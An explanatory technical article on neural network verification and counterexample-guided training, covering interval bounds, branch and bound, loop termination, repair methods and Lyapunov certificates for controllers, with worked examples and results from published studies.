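# Training neural networks against a verifier, and the risk of overfitting the checker

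## What does a neural network verifier check, and how could training overfit it?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network follows a stated rule on every input in a given set. The sets that matter are usually far too large to test one input at a time, so a verifier analyzes the whole set at once. If the proof succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate stating that no input in the set breaks the rule. If some input does break the rule, the verifier may instead find such an input, called a counterexample. Demand for these proofs comes mainly from applications where a rare failure could cause serious harm, such as aircraft collision warnings, power grids and medical devices.

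Researchers also use verifiers during training. They add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, or adjust the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) to improve the verifier's bound on the worst case. Both methods optimise for the verdict, so a network can pass more often without a matching improvement in the quality the verdict is meant to indicate. This is overfitting the checker, where a checker is anything that accepts or rejects a model's behaviour during training, such as a verifier, a search for counterexamples, a test suite, a proof assistant or another model.

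### The local robustness property

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, which to the network is a list of pixel values, computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and answers with the class that scores highest. Small, carefully designed changes to an image can flip that answer, even when a person would hardly notice them. The usual specification, meaning the formal statement of what the verifier must prove, rules such flips out around one image x₀ with correct label y:

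for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation radius ε caps it. With ε = 2/255, the pixel values in an ordinary image may each change by up to two steps out of 255, in any combination. The property is "local" because it covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in the neighbourhood is above zero, so verifying it means finding the sign of that minimum. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) formulates the problem this way.

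### Proved, violated or unknown

A verifier gives one of three answers: the property is proved, a counterexample has been found, or the result is unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues point out, an attack, meaning a search for counterexamples that usually follows the network's gradients, is complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, because a true property has no counterexamples. Such an attack is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample that exists.

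The field's annual competition scores these failures very differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample.

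Having both qualities at once takes a lot of computation, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their proof. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every condition in a set, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input, each condition becomes a few neurons that output 1 when the input satisfies it, and the last neuron adds up the results. With m conditions, an input that solves the puzzle gives an output of m.

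The delicate step is forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1, since a network accepts any real number. Katz and colleagues used a group of neurons for this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it also accepted every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only at 0 and 1. ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three values.

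ReLUs make verification difficult because k of them can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the network is a linear function that standard methods handle quickly.

Not every network is hard to verify. One old benchmark consists of 186 questions about small networks that give turn advice to aircraft. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186, taking less than two minutes on each. Larger image classifiers are harder. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks trained to be provable. The competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them and left 2,994 undecided. The worst case was a network that classified 85.37% of its test images correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 60.28% of the images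 and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true share of robust images lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The property to prove is f > 0, so f is the margin. The property is easy to check by hand. For negative x, h₂ is zero and f = x + 1.5, which increases from 0.5 to 1.5. For positive x, the two ReLUs increase at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1 and f stays at 1.5. The true range of f is [0.5, 1.5], and the property holds.

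Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that attempts the same proof with the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. On [−1, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a lower limit for f of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the opposite combination gives an upper limit of 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This interval includes zero, so the proof fails. The bounds are correct but loose because IBP doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x. Reaching −0.5 would require x to be −1 (for h₁ = 0) and 1 (for h₂ = 1) at the same time.

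The remedy is to split the problem. Cut the inputs at x = 0 and compute the intervals again on each half:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Interval bounds on f | True range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 2.5] | 1.5 throughout |

Both halves now have a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the property. The intervals on the right half are still loose, but not enough to prevent the proof.

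This is branch and bound. The pseudo-code in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) keeps a list of regions, picks one, splits it, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest output in each piece. The lower bound comes from a method such as IBP, and the upper bound can be the output at any point in the piece. A piece whose lower bound is above zero needs no more work. A point with an output of zero or less is a counterexample and ends the search. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. The best tools of 2026 still follow it, with tighter bounds than plain intervals. For images, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on whether a given ReLU is on or off instead of dividing the input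 range. In the example, the two kinds of split are the same because h₂ switches on at x = 0.

The same looseness appears in other networks. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, show a small two-input network in which the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3, while interval bounds allow it to lead by 0.6. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built image-sized networks from many pairs of ReLUs that share an input, as h₁ and h₂ do. Simple algebra guarantees that all of these networks are robust. Given ten minutes per problem, five leading verifiers each confirmed between 31 and 36 of the 46.

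Randomized smoothing gives a different kind of certificate. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and uses the vote to compute a radius within which that answer holds with high statistical confidence.

### Three losses in order

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the network does badly. To make a network robust, one would like to lower the worst loss anywhere in the neighbourhood of each training image. Computing that number exactly is as hard as verification itself, so in practice researchers replace it with something they can compute. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, lay out how the substitutes relate to it:

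loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a sound verifier's bound

The left-hand inequality holds because an attack returns one actual input from the neighbourhood, and the loss at that input cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The right-hand inequality holds because a sound lower bound on the margin never exceeds the true minimum, and the usual losses grow as the margin shrinks.

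For the example network, we can use the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), a standard choice for two classes. An attack that starts at x = 0.5 and follows the gradient doesn't move, because the function is flat there. It returns f = 1.5, a loss of 0.20. The true worst case is f = 0.5 at x = −1, a loss of 0.47. The interval bound of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97.

Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, while certified training minimises the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, or a mixture of the two. Lowering the attack's loss may not lower the true worst-case loss, because the network may only have become harder to attack. A sound verifier's bound does cap the true worst-case loss, so a certificate obtained by lowering it is real, but training for it makes the network worse in other ways.

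### Four ways to overfit a checker

A checker may accept false claims. If the constant in the example is changed from 0.5 to −0.1, f drops below zero for every x under −0.9. An attack that starts anywhere to the right of zero still finds f flat at 0.9, so the network passes. A few random restarts would find the counterexamples here, but in an image with thousands of pixel values the region containing them can be tiny. Training that rewards passing such an attack therefore rewards networks whose counterexamples are hidden as well as networks that have none. Verifiers are supposed to accept only true claims, but their code has bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained networks with counterexamples that attacks miss, and found that three well-known verifiers certified false properties. Rounding can also lead to false certificates, because verifiers mostly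 reason about exact real numbers, while computers calculate with rounded ones.

A checker may also reject true claims, and training can then change the network just to make it provable. The network in the original example is robust, but intervals cannot prove it. The interval lower bound is 0.5 minus the weight on h₂, which is 1, so training on the bound would shrink that weight. At a weight of 0.4, the bound rises to 0.1 and intervals can prove robustness without any splitting. The true worst case is still 0.5, so the pass rate has risen without any gain in robustness. But f, which used to be flat for positive x, now slopes upward, and if a flat function suited the data, the network fits them less well. Müller and colleagues call this effect over-regularisation and blame it for the poor accuracy of networks trained on interval bounds.

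A perfectly sound and complete verifier would fix both of those faults, but it wouldn't fix a specification that fails to capture what people want. Some authors, including Szász and colleagues, define robustness as keeping whatever label the network gives to x₀, right or wrong. A network that calls every image a cat satisfies that definition everywhere, at any radius. Requiring the correct label, as in the formula above, fixes this problem. So does the usual measure, certified accuracy, which counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. Other problems with specifications are harder to fix. A radius of 2/255 covers faint noise but not an ordinary change of lighting or camera angle. If the radius is so large that the neighbourhood includes images a person would label differently, the specification can even require wrong labels.

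The problem is easier to see with language. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which small networks must recognise, for instance, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generate rewordings of each question, convert them into lists of numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then has to prove that the network answers correctly throughout the box. But people want a correct answer however the question is worded. The guarantee doesn't cover a rewording that lands outside the box, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on those boxes to get it right.

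Finally, the checker may run on too few inputs. Each certificate of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one input, so a network can be provably robust around its training images and fragile around new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers usually want to know about all the relevant neighbourhoods rather than a single one. Researchers usually certify a sample of test images, up to 10,000, which gives a fair estimate for images of the same kind but no guarantee for the next image. Proofs over the entire input space exist where that space is small. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks, each with two to six numbers describing the system's state, in which the verifier had to prove safety for every state within fixed limits.

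## How are counterexamples fed back into training, and does the loop end?

Counterexample-guided training feeds the verifier's counterexamples back into the training data in a loop:

1. Train the network on the data.
2. Run the verifier on the trained network.
3. If the verifier proves the property, stop.
4. If it returns counterexamples, pair each one with an output that the specification allows.
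5. Add these pairs to the training data and go back to step 1.

The verifier may also run out of time, and then the loop has neither a proof nor anything new to train on.

The loop comes from program synthesis, which tries to generate programs automatically from a description of what they should do. Solar-Lezama and colleagues proposed the loop in 2006, and it is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One part of the system proposes a program, and another searches for an input on which the program fails. The next program has to handle that input and all the earlier ones. Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural network verification around 2010.

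When a program has a finite number of possible inputs, the loop must end. Each new candidate handles all the counterexamples found so far, so none can recur, and eventually there are no inputs left to fail on. But a neural network takes real numbers as inputs, and any interval contains infinitely many. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) point out in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that the guarantee for programs does not carry over.

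### A loop worked by hand

Suppose the model is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx, and the property is that f(x) > 0 for every x from 0 to 1.

| Round | a | b | f(0) | f(1) | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | counterexample at x = 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | counterexample at x = 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | proved |

The second line satisfies the property at x = 1 but fails at x = 0. By round 3 the data contain both points, and any line that is positive at both is positive everywhere between them, because f(x) = (1 − x)·f(0) + x·f(1) is a weighted average of two positive numbers. The loop has to keep x = 1 when it adds x = 0. Otherwise the next refit could return to the first line, and the loop could alternate between the two lines forever.

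A network with a hidden layer has no such pair of points. Two ReLUs are enough to make a V shape:

ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(c − x) − 0.1 = |x − c| − 0.1

With c = 0.5, the output is 0.4 at both ends and −0.1 in the middle. If the loop adds x = 0.5 to the data, retraining can move the V to c = 0.3, which makes the output positive at 0, 0.5 and 1 but negative at 0.3. Adding x = 0.3 can move the V again. This V is below zero over a width of only 0.2, so a handful of added points would eventually leave no position where the output is positive at every data point. But larger weights make the V narrower, and a narrow enough V fits between any two points in a finite dataset.

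The loop would have to end if training guaranteed an output of at least δ at every stored point and a slope of at most L everywhere, but ordinary training guarantees neither. Under those conditions, every new counterexample would be at least δ/L away from all the old ones, and a bounded set can hold only finitely many points with that spacing. With δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the interval from 0 to 1 can hold 11 such points. With five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and distance measured as the largest change in any one of them, the limit is 11⁵, or about 161,000.

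### When the loop must end and when it need not

Boetius and colleagues study the loop as a way to repair a trained network, which means changing its weights until it satisfies a specification while harming its other behaviour as little as possible. They distinguish two kinds of verifier. An optimal verifier returns the worst violation in the whole set, while an early-exit verifier stops at the first violation it comes across. Most available tools are of the early-exit kind. The results on whether the loop always ends are as follows:

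| Model | Inputs covered by the property | Verifier | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A bounded set with flat faces | Optimal | Yes |
| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier | A box | Optimal | Yes |
| Neural network | A bounded set | Optimal | Open question |
| Neural network | An unbounded set | Optimal | No |
| Any, including linear models | Any | Early-exit | No |

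Both positive results assume a linear specification and rely on the worst violation being at a corner of the input set. This is always true of a linear model, as in the worked example, and a set with flat faces has a finite number of corners. It is also true of a single ReLU neuron when the input set is a box, because the neuron's output moves in only one direction as one input increases and the others stay fixed. The number of corners can still be enormous, since a box with 28 inputs has about 268 million.

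With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even for a very simple model. Boetius and colleagues give the example f(x) = θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, so θ must be at least 1. Each refit chooses the θ closest to zero that satisfies the counterexamples so far. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. These are all real counterexamples, but each refit raises θ just enough to remove the latest one, so θ never gets past 1/2. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 immediately, and the refit to θ = 1 would end the loop.

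If the inputs are unbounded, an optimal verifier is not enough either. In the simplest version of the proof, the network has one adjustable number θ, and the property is

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

Setting θ = −1 solves this, because the second term is then 1, but the training objective in the example penalises negative θ. Starting from θ = 1, the verifier can return x = 1, where the left-hand side is zero. The refit then moves to θ = 2, the verifier returns x = 2, and θ and x both grow without limit.

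Specifications used in practice cover bounded sets, such as a box around an image. Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop ends for these sets because, as in the V example, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin argue in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024) that the loop ends with high probability. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property, and that learning theory limits the number of examples needed to learn it. This seems too optimistic. Such theorems guarantee a low error rate on randomly drawn inputs, but a proof requires no errors at all, and the verifier searches for any that remain.

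Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop ends, no other network that satisfies the property does better than the repaired one on the chosen measure of performance, at least among networks with similar weights. This is because each refit solves an easier problem, in which the network only has to satisfy the property at a limited list of stored points. If the best solution to the easier problem also satisfies the full property, it is the best solution to the harder problem too. But the proof assumes that every refit satisfies the property at all the stored points and finds a minimum, and adding examples to a dataset and retraining doesn't guarantee either.

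### Stronger and weaker sources of counterexamples

In experiments the loop usually ends. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 cases from the ACAS Xu aircraft-advice networks and 50 cases of a network that reads handwritten digits. They compared an optimal verifier, which finds the worst violation, with an early-exit verifier, which stops at any violation, and at least one of the two led to a successful repair in every case. Repair with the optimal verifier took fewer rounds in 79% of the aircraft cases and 56% of the digit cases. But finding the worst violation takes longer, and they report that the early-exit verifier was faster overall in 97% of the aircraft cases and 86% of the digit cases. The endless sequence in their proof depends on an unlucky series of counterexamples, which did not occur in these experiments.

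They also tried an attack, which on the digit network was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations. They ran the attack until it found nothing more, and only then called the verifier, which often still found several more counterexamples.

For linear models the loop is unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues tested a database index in which each model is a straight line that predicts where a record is stored, and the prediction may be off by at most a fixed number of places. The worst error is at one end of the line's interval, so they applied the error limit at both ends and solved for the best line directly. With the stricter error limit, this worked for 72% of the models. The other 28% had no valid line, because the direct method finds one whenever it exists. Two existing repair loops succeeded on only 58% and 30% of the models, so they failed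 on many that had a solution.

### Feeding back more than one point

A single counterexample gives training very little information, so most practical work has tried to get more out of each call to the verifier. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), Wei, Jia and colleagues trained networks for five jobs inside databases and operating systems. Their system, Ouroboros, gets several counterexamples from the verifier, taken from different parts of the input set, and samples more points around each one. After retraining, it tests the network on old counterexamples. If any still fail, it resumes training without calling the verifier.

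Each counterexample also needs a correct output. For the database index this is easy, because the records are in order and the system can look up where any key belongs. Sometimes the specification only sets a limit. If the output must be below 10 and the network gives 20, we can't tell whether the right answer is 5 or 9. In such cases Ouroboros adds a penalty to the loss based on how far the output exceeds the limit.

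The table compares Ouroboros with a plain loop that only adds the verifier's counterexamples. It lists the accuracy from ordinary training first, then the accuracy of the verified network.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record in a database | 1-1000-1 and 1-100-1 | 47 s | 47 s | – | – |
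| Predict how long a program will need a piece of memory | 13-300-300-4 | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0%, 87.6% | 23.2%, 100% |
| Estimate how many rows a query will return | 4-500-1 | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9%, 88.0% | 1.6%, 100% |
| Predict how fast a storage drive will respond | 9-300-300-1 | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1%, 97.7% | 1.9%, 100% |
| Tell whether a place in Boston has a crime on record | 2-50-50-1 | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9%, 99.5% | 4.7%, 78.6% |

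The row-count network needed two rounds, and the larger index network passed the first time. The last column is weak evidence because Wei and colleagues collected those counterexamples during the loop, so a network that has passed the verifier should get them right. The crime network is the exception because its specification allowed false alarms on up to 2.5% of inputs, so the loop could end with some counterexamples left. Accuracy on ordinary test data is better evidence, and it hardly changed.

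Zavatteri and colleagues rely more heavily on artificial neighbours. Their networks take 28 inputs describing a room with a robot in it, such as the distance to the nearest child, and produce eight scores for how appropriate various actions would be. The networks are small, ranging from six hidden layers of nine neurons to ten layers of ten. In each round the verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples. The system corrects each one by changing the scores as little as possible to satisfy the rule. It then makes 20 noisy copies of the result and keeps those that still obey the rule.

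They tested two rules, each with five network shapes and three learning rates. The first was that no action may score lower than mopping when a child is within 60 cm. All 15 runs ended in a proof, after 16 to 65 rounds, and the error on test data stayed about the same. The second rule was that mopping close to a person must never score higher than mopping close to an animal. These runs also all ended in a proof, but they varied much more. Some took two rounds, while the longest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. By then the loop had added 118,480 artificial examples to a training set of 8,840 real ones.

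### Feeding back regions

Training on individual points leaves gaps between them, however many are used, so *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) trains on whole regions instead. It divides the specified inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to bound the network's outputs on each box. The loss for a box is the distance between the worst output the bounds allow and the nearest output the specification accepts. If the loss is zero on every box, the network meets the specification. Each training step reduces these losses together with the ordinary error on the data. ART then halves the boxes with the largest losses, since smaller boxes have tighter bounds. In a small example with two inputs, cutting one box into four reduced the worst loss from 8.4 to 6.5 before any weights changed. Training brought it to zero after 11 steps, with 76 boxes.

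Lin and colleagues applied ART to the 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate their safety properties. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. ART produced a proof for all 36 within 100 passes through the data, and for 34 without the splitting. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by how often each new network agreed with the old one, which was 96.1% on average. Some disagreement is desirable because the old networks were unsafe.

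On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, training stalled before the network satisfied every property. After 100 passes, a network with hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 neurons satisfied 481 of 500 properties. The network that came with the dataset satisfied 328 but was more accurate, at 99.87% against 96.83%.

Lin and colleagues also tried training on individual counterexamples, using eight of the aircraft networks, but this mostly failed. That conflicts with the success of Boetius and colleagues on the same family of networks. The counterexamples were probably good enough, but Lin and colleagues' training on them was too weak. They added a penalty to the loss and stopped after 20 passes through the data because the results were no longer improving, whereas the repair method used by Boetius and colleagues treats each stored counterexample as a condition that the new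 weights must meet.

A system can refine how it divides up the inputs instead of training on bounds. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) does this for controllers that learn by trial and error. It divides the possible states of the controlled system into boxes. The network receives the limits of a box instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the box. This leaves a finite number of cases, so a standard model checker, which explores all possible sequences of steps, can test the property. Where the property fails, Trainify splits the box in two and continues training.

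In one task, a car must eventually reach the top of a hill. If the check fails for a box covering positions 0 to 0.2, Trainify splits it into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 for the next round. Some failures are false alarms, because the checker overestimates where the car might go next, but Trainify splits those boxes too. The trained controllers for all six tasks passed their checks, and their rewards were close to those from ordinary training. The checker needs only one action per box, so its workload depends on the number of boxes rather than the size of the network. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), who propose a rival method, list slow training and lower rewards among the drawbacks of putting a verifier in the loop.

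### Losing earlier fixes

The straight-line example showed that a refit can undo an earlier fix if the loop discards old counterexamples. A network can get worse even when the loop keeps old counterexamples. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, ran a loop on squeezeDet, a convolutional network that finds cars in pictures of roads. They used a program instead of a verifier. It made artificial pictures by placing cars on a background and varying things like brightness, so the correct answer was always available. Any picture the network got badly wrong counted as a counterexample.

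Adding 750 counterexamples to a training set of 1,500 ordinary pictures raised precision, the share of reported cars that were really there, by about 14 percentage points on new sets of difficult pictures. Precision rose by 5 points when the 750 added pictures were instead cropped, flipped or blurred copies of the ordinary ones.

Repeating the process gave a less clear result. In each round, Dreossi and colleagues trained four versions with different numbers of counterexamples and carried the best one forward. The version they chose in round two had 86% precision on first-round counterexamples that they had kept out of training. All four versions in round three did worse, at 71% to 84%, even though their training data still included first-round counterexamples. Part of this drop is due to luck in round two's best version. Average precision on those pictures across all four versions fell from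 80% in round one to 78% and then 76%. That is a small decline in noisy data, and precision on ordinary test pictures stayed above 98% throughout.

A verifier checks the whole specified set again in every round, so it would catch any such loss there. Forgetting would then add rounds but could not go unnoticed in the final network. Without a verifier, the only sign of progress is that counterexamples become harder to find. Dreossi and colleagues needed 6 hours to find enough of them in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard this as informal evidence of a safer network, but the search would also take longer if the remaining failures were of a type that random sampling rarely produces.

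### What a proof at the end rules out

If the loop ends in a proof and the verifier is sound, the specified set contains no counterexamples. For that property and that set, the proof rules out overfitting, where the network just memorises the counterexamples it trained on. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set. For example, f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x can be proved positive from 0 to 1, but it is negative for every x above 1.8.

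The proof also doesn't cover behaviour outside the stated property, which can leave a lot unchecked. In the robot experiment, the training data contained people's ratings of each action. In about three quarters of the cases with a child within 60 cm, those ratings broke the first rule, because people had scored some other action lower than mopping. The loop therefore trained the network to contradict the human judgements it was supposed to learn. That may be the right decision for safety, but the verifier can't establish whether it is.

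The second rule has an even simpler loophole. A network that ignores its inputs and always gives the same scores satisfies it automatically, since mopping then scores the same near a person as near an animal. Many of the certified networks may have become nearly constant in this way, which would explain why the test error was 0.066 or 0.067 in 17 of the 30 runs, across all five network shapes. Zavatteri and colleagues do not report this happening, and the error figures alone are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

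The verifier's soundness matters more in a loop, because the loop stops at the first certificate, even if it is false. A run of 136 rounds submits 136 different networks to the same verifier. If the verifier has a bug that only a few networks trigger, each round is another chance to trigger it.

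## Does the loop work for controllers that must be safe in every state?

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action, such as a motor torque, many times a second. Its specification can cover a whole region of states instead of the neighbourhoods of separate inputs, so a proof leaves no gaps inside the region. Counterexample-guided training has produced such proofs, mostly for systems whose state is described by ten or fewer numbers.

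### Lyapunov and barrier functions

"The pendulum ends up upright" is a claim about an unlimited number of future moments, while a verifier checks a function of one input. Control engineers get around this with a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state a number. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy. It must meet three conditions:

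1. V is zero at the target state.
2. V is positive at every other state in the region.
3. V decreases along every trajectory, meaning the path that the system follows from any state other than the target.

A trajectory that stays in the region must then approach the target, as a marble that loses energy settles at the bottom of a bowl. If the state x changes at the rate f(x), then V changes at the rate V̇ = ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. This rate depends only on the current state, so a verifier can check the third condition without simulating trajectories.

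Engineers traditionally design V by hand, or have a program search for a polynomial that works. Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a simple example in 2011:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

A neural network can represent many more functions. Training it also requires no labelled examples, because any function that meets the conditions will do. The loss only has to penalise violations at sampled states, whereas the loops in the previous section needed an acceptable output for every counterexample.

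The design of the network can guarantee some of the conditions. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) uses V(x) = (φ(x)·x)² + ε‖x‖², where φ is the network's output and ε here is a small positive constant. With the target at x = 0, this V is zero there and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are, so only the third condition is left to check.

Barrier functions prove that a system stays safe, without proving that it reaches a target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier function h as zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Throughout the safe set, h must change at a rate of at least −αh, for some fixed positive α. At the edge, h is zero, so it cannot fall further and no trajectory can leave the safe set. A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. A trajectory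 that starts with V below some level stays below it, so the trajectory is safe if every state below that level is safe.

### One loop by hand

Suppose a cart has position x and velocity v, both between −1 and 1, and should come to rest at x = 0. The controller sets the acceleration to −x − bv, and the candidate Lyapunov function is V = x² + cxv + v². The numbers b and c stand in for the weights of a controller network and a Lyapunov network. A little algebra gives

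V̇ = (c − 2b)v² − cx² − bcxv

Training starts from two sampled states, (1, 1) and (1, −1), written as position and velocity. The loss at each is ReLU(V̇ + 0.1), which is zero once V falls at a rate of at least 0.1. When the loss reaches zero, the loop calls a solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver searches the box for a state, other than the target, where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the samples and resumes training.

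| Round | b | c | V̇ | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −v² | (1, 0), where V̇ = 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −x² − 0.5xv | (0.25, −1), where V̇ = 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −x² − xv − v² | no counterexample |

The first V is the ordinary energy of a weight on a spring, which stops falling for an instant whenever the weight is still. Suppose retraining fixes this by moving c to 1. Lowering c or raising b can remove the next counterexample, and in the table b rises.

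The original controller was already stable. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, V̇ is −0.5x² − 0.25xv − 0.5v², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The loop changed a good controller to fit a poor V. Training both together always carries this risk, because the loss penalises the pair without identifying which one is at fault. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits such changes by adding a penalty for departing from the original controller's actions.

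### How large are the systems?

Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov network together in this way in 2019. Abate and colleagues developed a similar loop for Lyapunov networks in 2020 and released the tool FOSSIL in 2021. Abate remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many different problems.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It compares its own tool, also called Hyperlyve, with the tools FOSSIL 2.0 and LyZNet and a two-stage method (Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang, 2025). Times are in seconds, and each run was limited to one hour.

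| System | State variables | FOSSIL 2.0 | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo example | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| The same, with x₁ up to ±100 | 2 | over 3,600 | 175 | over 3,600 | 19 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | over 3,600 | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-joint robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
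| Epidemic spreading among 4 places | 4 | 3.1 | over 3,600 | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic spreading among 10 places | 10 | over 3,600 | not run | not run | 77 |

Hyperlyve took about 40 times as long on the arm as on the ten-place epidemic, though the arm has fewer state variables. The arm's equations involve sines and cosines, while the epidemic's are quadratic, and the arm's Lyapunov network was more complicated. Only the pendulum and the arm have controllers. These were already finished, and Hyperlyve trained only a V for each.

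Zhou and colleagues handled larger systems by dividing them up. They studied string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a line of vehicles. Each vehicle has its own V, whose value at the next time step may be at most a weighted sum of the current values for that vehicle and its neighbours, plus a term for outside disturbances. The weights add up to less than 1, so without disturbances the largest V in the line must shrink at every step.

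Each condition involves only one vehicle and its neighbours. Vehicles in equivalent positions can share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one vehicle of each kind. The loop needed two rounds for a line of vehicles, three for a formation of drones and six for a small power grid. Training and verification took about 18 minutes whether the line had 10 vehicles or 50. Without shared certificates, 10 vehicles took about 30 minutes, and the 50-vehicle run did not finish within four hours.

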